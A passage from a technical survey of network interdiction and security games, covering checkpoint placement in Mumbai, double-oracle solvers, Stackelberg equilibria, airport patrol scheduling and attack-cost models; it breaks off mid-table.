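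In both models, by the minimax theorem, an interdictor using the best random plan does exactly as well as one who sees the planned flow before choosing which arcs to remove. The user doesn't need to randomise, because the average of several flows is itself a flow and does at least as well as choosing among them at random.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the best fixed plan leaves at most $\Gamma+1$ times as much flow as the best random plan, in both the arc-based and path-based models. The arc-based value is at most $\Gamma$ times the path-based one. Neither bound can be improved. For example, if goods reach a depot on 100 tracks that carry 1 tonne each and then cross one of four bridges with unlimited capacity, an interdictor who can close three links leaves 97 tonnes with a fixed plan and 25 on average with a random one. With more tracks, the ratio approaches 4.

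The user can limit these losses by never sending more than some amount $\theta$ over any arc. Removing $\Gamma$ arcs then destroys at most $\Gamma\theta$, so a user who sends $F$ delivers at least $F-\Gamma\theta$. In the network with the road and three bridges, a limit of 60 tonnes lets the user send 180 tonnes and guarantees that at least 60 arrive. A linear program finds the best limit. Bertsimas and colleagues prove their bounds by comparing the other values with this guarantee.

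These bounds describe the largest possible gain, but often there is no gain. In the five-arc network with one removal, removing s→a leaves 4 units. The user can guarantee 4 units even when choosing its flows before the attack, by sending 4 through a and 4 through b, so no random plan can do better than the fixed one.

In another earlier network, goods cross a protected arc of capacity 6 and then two parallel arcs of capacity 5 each. The best single removal leaves a flow of 5, while the price method gave a lower bound of 3. If the interdictor tosses a coin to decide which parallel arc to remove, a user who must plan the flow before seeing the result can get at most 3 through on average.

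With one removal, the best random plan comes from solving Wood's integer program without requiring attacks to be whole numbers. Half an attack on each of two arcs becomes a probability of one half for each. The two models then give the same value, which a linear program finds quickly. With two removals, the path-based problem is already NP-hard. The arc-based problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of removals but is NP-hard in general.

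The choice of model should reflect how the user operates. *Contested Logistics* (2024), for example, fixes the paths of the connectors that carry supplies but lets packages move between connectors after an attack.

The choice also depends on what happens if the user can see more than expected. In the example with three bridges, closing two at random lets through an expected 100 tonnes, but all 300 get through if the user finds out in time which bridge is open. Closing the road and a random bridge never lets through more than 120 tonnes, only one more than the best fixed plan does. An interdictor that isn't sure it can keep the draw secret has good reason to prefer closing the road and a random bridge.

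### Checkpoints in Mumbai

After the terrorist attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of checkpoints on the city's roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this problem as a game in which the police place $k$ checkpoints and an attacker travels from one of several starting points, such as a landing point on the coast, to one of several targets. If the attacker reaches target $t$ without meeting a checkpoint, he gains its value $T(t)$ and the police lose the same amount. If he meets one, both get zero.

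Unlike Washburn and Wood's inspector, these checkpoints never miss an attacker, but the targets have different values. If all targets had the same value, the police could spread their checkpoints evenly over a minimum cut. With different values, they may have to guard the roads to an airport more heavily than those to a hotel, and they can no longer find the best plan from a single cut.

An earlier program called RANGER calculated how often each road should have a checkpoint and added up these probabilities along each route. With several checkpoints, the sum can overstate the chance of catching the attacker, because two checkpoints on the same route on the same day catch him only once. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the police have two checkpoints. Three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, and a single road leads from there to a target worth 2.

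RANGER's solution puts a checkpoint on each parallel road 3/5 of the time and on the last road 1/5 of the time. The chance of catching an attacker on the way to the second target is at most 11/15, so the expected loss is at least 8/15. (The paper lists this loss as 4/5, but its own general formula gives 8/15.) Adding the two probabilities would give a 4/5 chance and a loss of 2/5, but that counts the cases where both checkpoints are on his route twice. The best plan has an expected loss of only 4/9.

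The error grows with the value of the second target. If that target is worth 100, RANGER's plan loses almost 17. Police who always guarded the last road and put the other checkpoint on a random parallel road would lose only 2/3.

Working with separate probabilities is less risky in some problems. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints*, study a defender who protects nodes at random and an attacker who hits nodes to disrupt as many of their links as possible. Their method uses only the probability of protecting each node, and the resulting plan allows at most twice the smallest achievable damage.

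### The double-oracle method

An exact solution for Mumbai requires probabilities for whole sets of checkpoints, and there are too many sets to list. Even a 20-node network with a link between every pair of nodes has about two billion ways to place five checkpoints and more than $10^{18}$ routes. Jain and colleagues' program, RUGGED, uses a double-oracle method, which starts with a few plans and routes and adds others only when they are useful.

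1. Choose a few checkpoint plans and a few routes.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only these. A linear program gives the best probabilities for each side.
3. Find the best plan for the police against the attacker's current probabilities, searching all possible plans.
4. Find the best route for the attacker against the police's current probabilities, searching all possible routes.
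5. If neither improves on the small game's result, stop. Otherwise add them and return to step 2.

When the method stops, each side's probabilities are a best response to the other's among all possible strategies, so they are an equilibrium of the full game. The method must stop, since at worst it adds every plan and route. Before then, steps 3 and 4 give a lower and an upper bound on the game's value, so an analyst can stop early with a known limit on the error.

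Suppose three separate roads A, B and C lead to targets worth 6, 3 and 1, and the police have one checkpoint. The small game starts with road B as the only option for each side.

| Round | Police may guard | Attacker may take | Expected loss in the small game | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 0 | Attacker: A |
| 2 | B | A, B | 6 | Police: A |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 2 | None |

In the last round, the police guard A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so the attacker expects 2 on either road. The police never guard road C, but its target is worth only 1, so the attacker has no reason to go there. The method finds the equilibrium without adding C to the small game.

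In a real road network, steps 3 and 4 are both NP-hard. The police have to cover as many of the attacker's likely routes as possible with a few checkpoints. The attacker has to find a route that avoids as many likely plans as possible. An ordinary shortest-path calculation can't find that route because the checkpoints in a plan appear together. RUGGED solves an integer program for each step.

Lin and colleagues found that a shortcut for the attacker's step works poorly. They calculated the best route against each plan separately, but in their tests on small networks, one of these routes was also the best against the random mixture only 54 percent of the time.

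### From southern Mumbai to the whole city

Jain and colleagues tested RUGGED on parts of southern Mumbai with up to 252 road junctions. With four checkpoints, there are about $10^{10}$ plans and at least $10^{12}$ routes. They also compared it with RANGER on smaller parts of the city, where target values averaged 500. With two checkpoints and 45 junctions, RANGER's plan was suboptimal in 90 percent of trials, and its expected loss averaged 215 more than necessary.

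RUGGED needed more than nine hours for four checkpoints, so it was too slow for a whole city. Two years later, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe introduced a faster version, SNARES, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*.

The first is a better starting point. SNARES begins by solving the game with only the most valuable target, which Washburn and Wood's minimum cut does quickly. It draws several checkpoint plans from that cut and, for each plan, adds a short route that avoids it. The starting plans need to be well chosen, because starting with random checkpoints made RUGGED slower.

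The second difference is that SNARES first looks for a plan or route that is merely better than the current ones. For the police, it picks checkpoints greedily, which achieves at least 63 percent of the greatest possible improvement over having no checkpoints. For the attacker, it uses a modified shortest-path search that doesn't count the same plan twice. When these shortcuts find nothing better, SNARES turns to the difficult integer programs, so it still reaches the optimum within a small tolerance.

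| Checkpoints on the 252-junction map | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 10 min 26 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 33 min 34 s | 16 s |
| 4 | 9 h 32 min | 31 s |

The RUGGED times were published in 2011 and apparently come from a different computer, but hardware can't explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. SNARES also solved the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, about two hours for five and under two minutes for fifteen. The middle cases are hardest because the police have many sensible ways to place their checkpoints but too few checkpoints to close off the targets.

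These tests measure speed, not safety. The researchers placed the starting points and targets on the citywide map arbitrarily, and the model assumes that every checkpoint catches everyone who passes it.

*Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* shows how much a defender can lose by making that last assumption. In its example, one road leads to a junction from which the attacker can reach two targets. A defender who assumes checkpoints are perfect guards the shared road, since this seems to protect both targets. If a checkpoint there hardly ever works, the expected loss is $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Guarding the roads beyond the junction would reduce it to $\varepsilon/2$. The paper therefore gives each arc one probability of evasion with a checkpoint and another without, and adapts the double-oracle method to these probabilities.

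### Patrols that have to travel

A checkpoint plan can put officers at any set of places without accounting for travel time, but a patrol has to drive from one place to the next. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) models both the patrol and the attacker as travellers. It copies the road map once for each time step and links each place to those that a player can reach by the next step. A path through these layers is a complete timetable for a patrol or an attacker, and the patrol catches the attacker if the two are close enough at the same time.

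The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on how the payoffs count repeated meetings between the players. If the attacker is penalized at every meeting, as a speeding driver is fined each time he is caught, only the probability that each player uses each link matters, and an equilibrium can be found by solving a linear program of moderate size. If the first meeting ends the attack, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard.

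A small example shows why. An attacker chooses the upper or lower road in each of two stages. The patrol tosses a coin at the start to pick a road and stays on that side for both stages. Whatever the attacker does, the expected number of meetings is one. But if he switches sides, he meets the patrol exactly once, while if he stays on one side, he meets it twice or not at all. An attacker who wants to avoid capture should therefore stay on the same side, because if he gets through the first stage, he knows the patrol is on the other one. The separate probabilities for each road don't include this information.

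Černý and colleagues used the double-oracle method for the harder case. They applied it to pursuit in Lower Manhattan, poaching in Minnewaska State Park in New York and supply deliveries in the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, whose map has 721 nodes and 1,229 links. Listing every path and solving one large linear program did not finish within six hours, even on games of modest size. The double-oracle method solved games with around $10^{10}$ paths because the equilibria used only a tiny fraction of them.

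The size of a game did not reliably predict how long it took to solve. In some of the park games, giving the poacher more time made the problem larger but quicker to solve. With the extra time, the poacher could reach a very valuable spot and almost always went there, so the solver had fewer alternatives to evaluate.

### What the name "security game" leaves open

The games for Mumbai, the imperfect checkpoints and the layered maps are all zero-sum, although they were presented as security games. In a security game, a defender guards targets against an attacker, but the term doesn't specify the payoffs. The payoffs in the Mumbai model are opposite only because catching the attacker is worth zero to both sides. If the attacker fears prison more than the police value an arrest, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant.

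Lin and colleagues' sensor game allows for this. When a sensor detects an intrusion, the defender gains and the intruder loses, and the amounts can differ between players and between targets. The game has the same kind of network and routes as the Mumbai model, but announcing the probabilities may improve the defender's result. An analyst should therefore test a security game's payoffs, as described earlier, before choosing a method to solve it.

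## Solving security games with payoffs that are not opposite

When a security game is not zero-sum, the defender has to plan with both its own payoffs and the attacker's. As before, the defender commits to probabilities and the attacker then picks a target.

### Targets, guards and coverage

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) sets out the standard model. A defender spreads $m$ identical guards over a list of targets, and an attacker strikes one of them. Each target has four payoffs, because each player has one for an attack that meets a guard and another for an attack that doesn't. The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded, so a guard at one airport terminal doesn't change the result of an attack on the terminal next door.

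The defender's plan therefore matters only through its coverage probabilities. Let $c_t$ be the probability that target $t$ has a guard. If the defender's payoffs for an attack on $t$ are $D_t^{g}$ with a guard and $D_t^{n}$ with none, and the attacker's are $A_t^{g}$ and $A_t^{n}$, the expected payoffs are

$$D_t(c)=c_tD_t^{g}+(1-c_t)D_t^{n},\qquad A_t(c)=c_tA_t^{g}+(1-c_t)A_t^{n}.$$

This makes the problem much smaller, because there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets but only 100 coverage probabilities. If any guard can go to any target, every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to at most $m$ can be achieved by a timetable. For example, two guards can cover three targets with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 by guarding the first and second targets on 50 percent of days, the first and third on 30 percent, and the second and third on 20 percent.

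Suppose the defender has one guard for two targets, a power station and a monument. The attacker wants publicity and so prefers the monument, while the defender would much rather lose the monument than the power station. If the guard is at the target that is attacked, both sides get nothing.

| Target | Defender's loss if unguarded | Attacker's gain if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | 10 | 4 |
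| Monument | 2 | 6 |

### Why the dual is no longer enough

Duality removed the user from the interdiction problem because the interdictor needed only the value of the user's best response. The attacker's choice of target is also a linear program, and its dual is

$$\min_v\;v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\ge A_t(c)\ \text{ for every target }t.$$

The dual gives the attacker's gain, but the defender needs to know its own loss. Suppose the guard spends 40 percent of the time at the power station and 60 percent at the monument. The attacker expects a gain of 2.4 from either target, so $v=2.4$. The defender expects to lose 6 from a strike on the power station and 0.8 from a strike on the monument, so $v$ alone does not determine the defender's loss.

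The analyst can't leave the attacker's choice to the solver either. A solver that may pick both the coverage and the target will guard the monument all the time, send the attacker there, and report a loss of zero. A real attacker would go to the power station and cost the defender 10. The model therefore needs an explicit condition that the attacked target $t^*$ is a best response:

$$A_{t^*}(c)\ge A_t(c)\quad\text{for every target }t.$$

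### One linear program per target

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the basic method in 2006. The analyst guesses which target the attacker will strike, finds the best coverage that makes the guess correct, and repeats this for every target. For target $t^*$, the linear program is

$$\max_c\;D_{t^*}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_t(c)\le A_{t^*}(c)\ \text{ for every }t,\qquad \sum c_t\le m,\qquad 0\le c_t\le1.$$

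The best of these solutions is the defender's best commitment. The method always finds it because, under any coverage, the attacker likes some target at least as much as any other.

In the example, let $p$ be the probability that the guard is at the power station. The attacker expects $4(1-p)$ from the power station and $6p$ from the monument.

| Assumed target | Coverage that makes it the attacker's favourite | Defender's loss | Best $p$ | Lowest loss |
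|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | $p\le0.4$ | $10(1-p)$ | 0.4 | 6 |
| Monument | $p\ge0.4$ | $2p$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The defender should guard the power station with probability 0.4 and expect to lose 0.8. Without randomising, the best it could do is guard the power station every day and lose 2. The two programs return the same coverage. The losses of 6 and 0.8 differ only because the attacker is indifferent between the targets and strikes a different one in each program.

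Some of the programs may have no solution. For example, if a third target were worth only 1 to the attacker, no placement of the single guard could make it the attacker's best choice, because the attacker can always expect at least 2.4 from one of the others. The analyst drops such targets.

The same method works for any leader-follower game small enough to write as a table. It uses one program for each of the follower's options, and each program has one variable for each of the leader's plans. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk merge these programs into one. The difficulty in solving such games therefore comes from having too many plans or responses to list, not from separate payoffs alone.

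Defenders often have more choices than whether to post a guard. *Computing Randomized Security Strategies in Networked Domains* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2011) lets the defender choose among several settings for each target, such as weak or strict firewall rules, each with its own cost. Its programs subtract the expected cost from the defender's payoff. The paper's optional budget constraint limits spending on each target separately, so an analyst with one overall budget has to add up the spending on all the targets.

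They also consider targets that depend on each other, such as factories in a supply chain. An attack on one target spreads along each link of a network with a given probability. If a parts factory has no value of its own but a fault there reaches a car worth 10 with probability 0.5, an attack on the factory causes an expected loss of 5. The analyst can calculate these indirect losses in advance and use the same linear programs, provided that security at other targets doesn't affect how far an attack spreads once it has got in. Letchford and Vorobeychik later proved that ignoring the links can produce a plan that is worse than the best one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of targets.

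### ERASER

Kiekintveld and colleagues combined the separate cases into one mixed-integer program, which they called ERASER. It has a variable $a_t$ for each target, equal to 1 for the target the attacker strikes and 0 for all the others. If $d$ is the defender's payoff and $k$ the attacker's, the program is

$$\max\;d$$

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum a_t=1, && a_t\in\{0,1\},\\
& \sum c_t\le m, && 0\le c_t\le1,\\
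& d-D_t(c)\le(1-a_t)Z && \text{for every target }t,\\
& 0\le k-A_t(c)\le(1-a_t)Z && \text{for every target }t.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $Z$ is a large constant. For the attacked target, $1-a_t=0$, so $d$ can't exceed the defender's payoff there. For every other target, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect.

The last line makes the attack a best response. Its left half requires $k$ to be at least the attacker's payoff from every target, and its right half requires $k$ to equal the payoff from the attacked target, so no other target can give the attacker a higher payoff.

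In the example's solution, $a=1$ for the monument, the coverage probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, $k=2.4$ and $d=-0.8$. The constant $Z$ should be at least as large as the biggest difference between two payoffs of the same player, which is 10 here. If the analyst sets it to 5, the constraint for the power station still restricts the solution when the attacker strikes the monument. The solver then returns a coverage of 0.417 and a loss of 0.83, which looks plausible but isn't optimal.

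Kiekintveld and colleagues compared ERASER with DOBSS, the fastest earlier method, which lists every assignment of guards. With 20 targets and five guards, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER 0.002 seconds. ERASER also solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 guards in 13.3 minutes.

If a guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, the analyst can use ORIGAMI, a method from the same paper, instead of an integer program.

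1. Start with the target that is worth most to the attacker when unguarded.
2. Add coverage until it is only as attractive as the next target on the attacker's list.
3. Cover both so that they stay equally attractive, until they match the third target, and so on.
4. Stop when the guards run out, or when a target has a guard all the time.

In the example, the monument starts at 6 and the power station at 4. Covering the monument a third of the time lowers it to 4. Dividing the rest of the guard's time so that the two targets stay equal gives final coverage of 0.6 for the monument and 0.4 for the power station. ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in about an hour and a half.

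The calculation doesn't use the defender's losses. If the power station were worth 1,000 to the defender instead of 10, the best commitment would still guard it only 40 percent of the time. The losses only determine which of the equally attractive targets the defender hopes the attacker will choose, and relying on that choice is riskier when the losses are larger.

### Comparison with the zero-sum plan

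A defender who ignores the attacker's gains and applies the zero-sum model to its own losses minimises the larger of $10(1-p)$ and $2p$. The two are equal at $p=5/6$, so the guard spends about 83 percent of the time at the power station.

| Coverage of the power station | Loss if attacked at the power station | Loss if attacked at the monument | Attacker's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 0.80 | Indifferent |
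| 0.41 | 5.90 | 0.82 | Monument |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.00 | Monument |
| 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Monument |

The defender loses about twice as much with the zero-sum plan as with the best commitment, but never more than 1.67, whatever the attacker wants. The zero-sum plan is the best one against an attacker who gains five times as much from the power station as from the monument. The defender believes the attacker gains less from the power station, so by using this plan it accepts a larger loss to protect against a threat it considers unlikely.

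The 0.4 plan relies on that belief being accurate. If the power station is really worth 5 to the attacker instead of 4, even a coverage of 0.41 is too low, and the attacker strikes the power station, for an expected loss of 5.9. A coverage of 0.46 would have kept the attacker at the monument, for an expected loss of only 0.92. In this example, guarding against moderate errors in the defender's estimate of the attacker's payoffs therefore adds little to the expected loss.

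### Strong and weak equilibrium

The loss of 0.8 is the strong Stackelberg value, because it assumes that the tie goes the defender's way.

Analysts mostly use the strong version, partly because a weak equilibrium may not exist. Suppose the attacker in the example breaks ties against the defender. The defender then loses 6 with a coverage of exactly 0.4, but only 0.82 with 0.41 and 0.802 with 0.401. The defender can always do better by moving slightly closer to 0.4 without reaching it, so no plan is best.

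Assuming that ties break in the defender's favour is often harmless. In this example, the defender can break the tie itself by moving a little coverage from the monument to the power station, which makes the monument strictly more attractive to the attacker. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that in almost all games that can be written as a table, the leader can get as close as it likes to the strong equilibrium payoff even if ties go against it.

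However, the plan is still close to a much worse outcome. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random, the best commitment is, with probability 1, either a fixed plan with no harmful tie or a random plan at which the follower has an equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. The theorem assumes that every entry of the payoff table is drawn separately, so it doesn't strictly cover large security games, which repeat the same few payoffs many times. But the example fits the result, and the leader's payoff differs by 5.2 between the two tied responses.

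A defender can prepare for an attacker who departs from the predicted choice by assuming that, among all targets whose payoff to the attacker is within $\delta$ of the best one, the attacker will choose the one that harms the defender most. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies this approach. It covers attackers who misread the coverage, analysts who misjudge the attacker's payoffs, and plain mistakes, and the defender doesn't need to know which of these it faces.

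In the example, keeping the monument ahead by $\delta$ requires a coverage of $(4+\delta)/10$ at the power station and gives a loss of $0.8+0.2\,\delta$. With $\delta=1$, the coverage is 0.5 and the loss is 1. As $\delta$ grows, the plan moves steadily towards the zero-sum plan, which is the extreme case of caution about the attacker's choice, and reaches it at about $\delta=4.3$.

Gan and colleagues prove that the payoff the defender gives up for this protection is usually proportional to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. However, the ordinary linear programs no longer suffice to compute the best robust plan, and even approximating it closely is NP-hard in general.

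### When guards must cover targets together

A small shift in coverage may be impossible if the guards have to follow fixed routes. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one guard who either patrols targets 1, 2 and 3 together or stays at target 4.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded | Defender's payoff, guarded |
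|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the guard spends half the time on patrol, the attacker expects a payoff of 0 from each of the first three targets and less from target 4. The strong equilibrium assumes the attacker chooses target 2, where the defender expects 50.

The defender can't bring this about. If the guard patrols slightly less, the attacker prefers target 3, and if the guard patrols slightly more, the attacker prefers target 1. Either way, the defender's payoff is close to 0. The highest payoff the defender can secure is just under 8.8, by having the guard patrol slightly more than 9/14 of the time so that the attacker goes to target 4.

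To avoid the error, the analyst first uses a linear program to check, for each target, whether any coverage would make the attacker strictly prefer it. The analyst then ignores the targets for which no such coverage exists and solves the game with the rest. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this took about as long as finding the strong equilibrium. They also generated random games in ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards and fixed routes. In 18 to 38 percent of the games, depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the equilibrium plan could secure. In 4 to 14 percent, a different plan would have secured more.

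The problem disappears if guards can skip any target on their route. The defender can then take a little coverage away from the target it wants attacked, provided that target has some, and leave the rest unchanged.

Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour also requires there to be only one defender. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) considers two defenders who each protect their own target and don't care about the other's. If the attacker is indifferent between the two targets, no choice favours both defenders, so the rule has no clear meaning.

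### If the attacker doesn't watch first

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities. Some attackers don't try to learn them, or can't because the guards work undercover. The two sides then in effect choose at the same time, and the defender may not know whether the attacker knows the probabilities.

In the example, the defender covers the power station with probability 0.4 whether the players move simultaneously or the attacker first observes the defender's commitment. With simultaneous moves, the attacker strikes the power station with probability 1/6 and the monument with probability 5/6. The defender can't gain by moving the guard, because a full-time guard at either target would save the same amount, $10\times\tfrac16=2\times\tfrac56\approx1.67$. The expected loss is 1.67, compared with 0.8 under an observed commitment. Announcing the probabilities helps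 the defender here because it changes where the attacker goes.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) explains when the Stackelberg and simultaneous-move games have the same solution. It shows that the defender's equilibrium strategies in the simultaneous-move game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. The defender can therefore find its coverage by solving a zero-sum game based on the attacker's gains instead of the defender's own losses. In the example, minimising the larger of $4(1-p)$ and $6p$ gives $p = 0.4$.

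The proof replaces the defender's losses with the attacker's gains and adjusts the attacker's probabilities to compensate. The defender decides where to put a guard by comparing each target's chance of attack multiplied by the harm a guard would prevent there. In the original game, these products are equal when the attacker chooses the targets with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6. After the replacement, they are equal at 3/5 and 2/5. The adjustment leaves the defender's choices unchanged, and the attacker's preferences depend only on the coverage, so the same coverage is part of an equilibrium in both games.

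When a simultaneous-move security game has several equilibria, the defender also can't pick the wrong one, because any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker. The attacker's payoff is the same in all of them, although the defender's may vary.

Korzhyk and colleagues then prove that, if guards can skip any target on their routes, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. If a plan gave the attacker more than the minimum possible, the defender could better protect all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them his favourites, so the plan couldn't have been the best commitment. A defender in such a game can use the Stackelberg plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

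This can fail when routes are fixed. In one example, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and no attacker would ever choose target 3 or 4. The defender doesn't mind an attack on target 1 but badly wants to avoid one on target 2.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded | Defender's payoff, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
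| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

Guarding targets 1 and 2 all the time makes the attacker prefer target 2 and gives the defender −2. When the attacker can observe the defender's commitment, the defender can raise this payoff to 9.5 by sending the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time, purely to keep target 1 attractive. If the attacker isn't watching, that time is wasted because it can't influence the attacker's choice. Minimising the attacker's gain also leads to the wrong commitment here, since it keeps the guard at targets 1 and 2 all the time.

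The result can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once. Suppose a guard at a very sensitive target would deter an attack but do little to limit the damage from one. A defender whose plan is visible should guard this target heavily, but one whose plan is hidden can't deter anyone and should put the guard where it limits damage.

Korzhyk and colleagues measured how often the two solutions differ, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting. With one attack and fixed routes of two or three targets, the Stackelberg plan was not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game in fewer than 6 percent of games, and in none when there were many possible routes. With two or three attacks, this happened much more often.

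### Airports and air marshals

Two related programs based on these games, ARMOR and IRIS, do not assume that the two sides' payoffs are opposite. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR since 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and the patrols of bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of IRIS in October 2009 to decide which flights carry armed marshals. US airlines were then flying about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day, far more than the marshals could cover.

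The airport is the simpler case because each dog team can go to any terminal. The Stackelberg plan is therefore also an equilibrium plan if attackers don't observe it, and a small shift in coverage can usually break a tie.

Air marshals have to fly complete tours that return to where they started, so they can't skip a flight. Korzhyk and colleagues considered letting marshals fly some legs as ordinary passengers. That would work only if the marshals could commit to not stopping a hijacking on those legs and attackers believed them. The check by Guo and colleagues is therefore more important for flight schedules than for dog patrols.

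Kiekintveld and colleagues extended ERASER to tours by assigning probabilities to whole schedules instead of single targets. On a made-up one-week problem based on real flight timetables, the extended program took 1.57 seconds, while DOBSS ran out of memory after about seven minutes. But with arbitrary schedules, the program's probabilities may not correspond to any workable timetable, so Kiekintveld and colleagues limited each tour to two flights and ruled out certain overlaps between tours.

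### Zero-sum and general-sum methods compared

| | Zero-sum interdiction | General-sum security game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs the analyst needs | One number for each outcome | Separate payoffs for defender and attacker |
| How the model represents the follower | The dual of the follower's problem gives the harm | A constraint makes the follower's choice a best response |
| Methods for a fixed plan | Wood's integer program, Benders decomposition | Work out the attacker's best response to each plan |
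| Methods for a random plan | Minimum cut, minimax linear program, double oracle | One linear program per target, ERASER, ORIGAMI |
| Tied responses | All equally harmful | May differ greatly, so the analyst must check that a small shift can settle the tie |
| Effect of announcing the probabilities | None on the value of the game | Often helps the leader |
| If the analyst misjudges the follower's aims | Harm can't exceed the calculated value | Harm can far exceed the calculated value |
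| Coverage of the power station in the example | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Loss in the example | At most 1.67 | 0.80 as predicted, 6 if the attacker strikes the power station |
| Number of responses the method can handle | Very large, because the dual covers every flow or path | Small enough to list, with one program or yes-or-no variable for each |

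## Interdicting a network user with separate costs or beliefs

The methods in the last section need one program, or one yes-or-no variable, for each target the attacker might strike. A network user may have too many routes to list, and the dual program that covered them all at once requires opposite payoffs. A modeller who gives each side its own payoff therefore needs another way to predict the user's choice. How hard that is depends on why the payoffs differ. One side may have costs, goals or beliefs that the other doesn't share, or the user may not choose the best route.

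### Attackers who pay for each attack

Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012), in *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs*, study supply convoys that keep moving after an ambush. The network user splits its traffic among the roads, and the interdictor makes up to $k$ attacks. Attack $a$ costs the interdictor $c_a$ and does harm $M_{ae}$ to each unit of traffic on arc $e$. If $f_e$ is the traffic on arc $e$ and $p_a$ the probability of attack $a$, the payoffs are

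$$u_{\text{user}}=-\sum p_aM_{ae}f_e,\qquad u_{\text{interdictor}}=\sum p_aM_{ae}f_e-\sum p_ac_a.$$

As shown earlier for costs of this kind, if both sides choose at once, the equilibria are the same as in a zero-sum game where the user gains whatever the interdictor spends. A linear program finds the user's traffic:

$$\min\;kR+\sum\lambda_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad R+\lambda_a\ge\sum_e M_{ae}f_e-c_a,\qquad R,\lambda_a\ge0,$$

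together with flow conservation. The right-hand side of the constraint is the interdictor's net gain from attack $a$, and the minimum is the sum of the $k$ largest gains. The condition $R\ge0$ is missing from the program as first printed, though a later version has it. Without it, the program can force the interdictor to make attacks that lose money.

Suppose one unit of supplies can travel by an upper or a lower road, and the interdictor can make one attack. An attack on the upper road does 102 units of harm per unit of supplies and costs 100, while an attack on the lower road does 3 and costs nothing. In equilibrium the user sends 103/105 of the supplies by the upper road because attacks there are expensive. The expected harm is 306/105, or about 2.91.

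The user does much better if the interdictor can watch the convoys before choosing. The user can then send just under 103/105 of its supplies by the upper road, which makes the lower road more profitable to attack. The interdictor attacks the few supplies on the lower road, and the harm falls to just over 6/105, or about 0.06.

This works only if the user has traffic to shift. On a single road with two ambush sites, one attack might do 5 units of harm and cost the interdictor 3, while the other does 3 and costs 1. Both give the interdictor a net payoff of 2, and the user can't break the tie. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium would assume that the interdictor chooses the less harmful attack, though there is no reason to expect this.

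Okamoto and colleagues therefore start from the simultaneous equilibrium and add tiny flows that make the interdictor prefer less harmful attacks wherever the network allows it. Where it doesn't, they assume the interdictor chooses the most harmful attack. The method runs in polynomial time, but a very different division of traffic might be even better, and the paper reports no computational tests.

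### Penalties for getting caught

The game is no longer equivalent to a zero-sum game if an attacker is penalized only when caught. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012) models an intruder who sends malicious data from several computers at once. The defender inspects a share of the traffic at various points, but inspection slows the network, so the total amount inspected is limited.

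If data from one computer evades detection with probability $\pi$ and the target is worth $\tau$, the defender expects to lose $\tau\pi$. The intruder expects to gain

$$\tau\pi-\gamma(1-\pi),$$

where $\gamma$ is the penalty for detection. The defender can deter this attack by pushing $\pi$ below $\gamma/(\tau+\gamma)$. A zero-sum model leaves out the penalty, so it can't represent deterrence.

The general-sum method solves one program for each combination of targets. With five computers and six options for each (five targets or no attack), there are $6^5=7{,}776$ combinations. Each program is also nonlinear, because the chances of evading successive inspection points multiply. Vaněk and colleagues compared the general-sum method with two zero-sum methods that ignore the penalty.

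| Method | Largest problem reported | Time |
|---|---|---|
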